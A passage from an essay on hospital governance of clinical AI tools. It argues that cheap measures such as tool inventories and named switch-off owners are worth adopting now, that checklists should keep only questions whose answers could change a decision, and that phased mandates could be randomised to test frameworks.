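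The case for acting now is strongest for the parts of a framework that need few resources. A list of tools lets a hospital find affected patients when a supplier announces a fault, and a named owner who can switch a tool off can limit the damage the same day. A trial is very unlikely to persuade a hospital to give these up. The case is much weaker for long checklists, such as one covering the 30 ethics and governance principles in the Melbourne framework, although its developers encourage organisations to drop questions that other procedures already answer.

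A reasonable rule is to keep a question only if some answer to it would change the decision. Every applicant will answer yes to "Does the tool respect human dignity?", but a poor answer to "What share of omitted allergies did your clinicians catch in testing?" could stop a launch. A hospital could start with a dozen questions like the second, add one whenever an incident reveals a gap, and delete any that has not affected a decision in two years, unless it covers a rare but serious risk.

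Anyone who makes a framework compulsory has an unusual opportunity to test it. If an accreditor such as the Joint Commission turned its voluntary guidance into a requirement, it would have to phase the change in, because its inspectors cannot visit every hospital at once. It could assign start dates at random for almost no cost, and the hospitals that start later would provide the comparison group that no framework has had so far.
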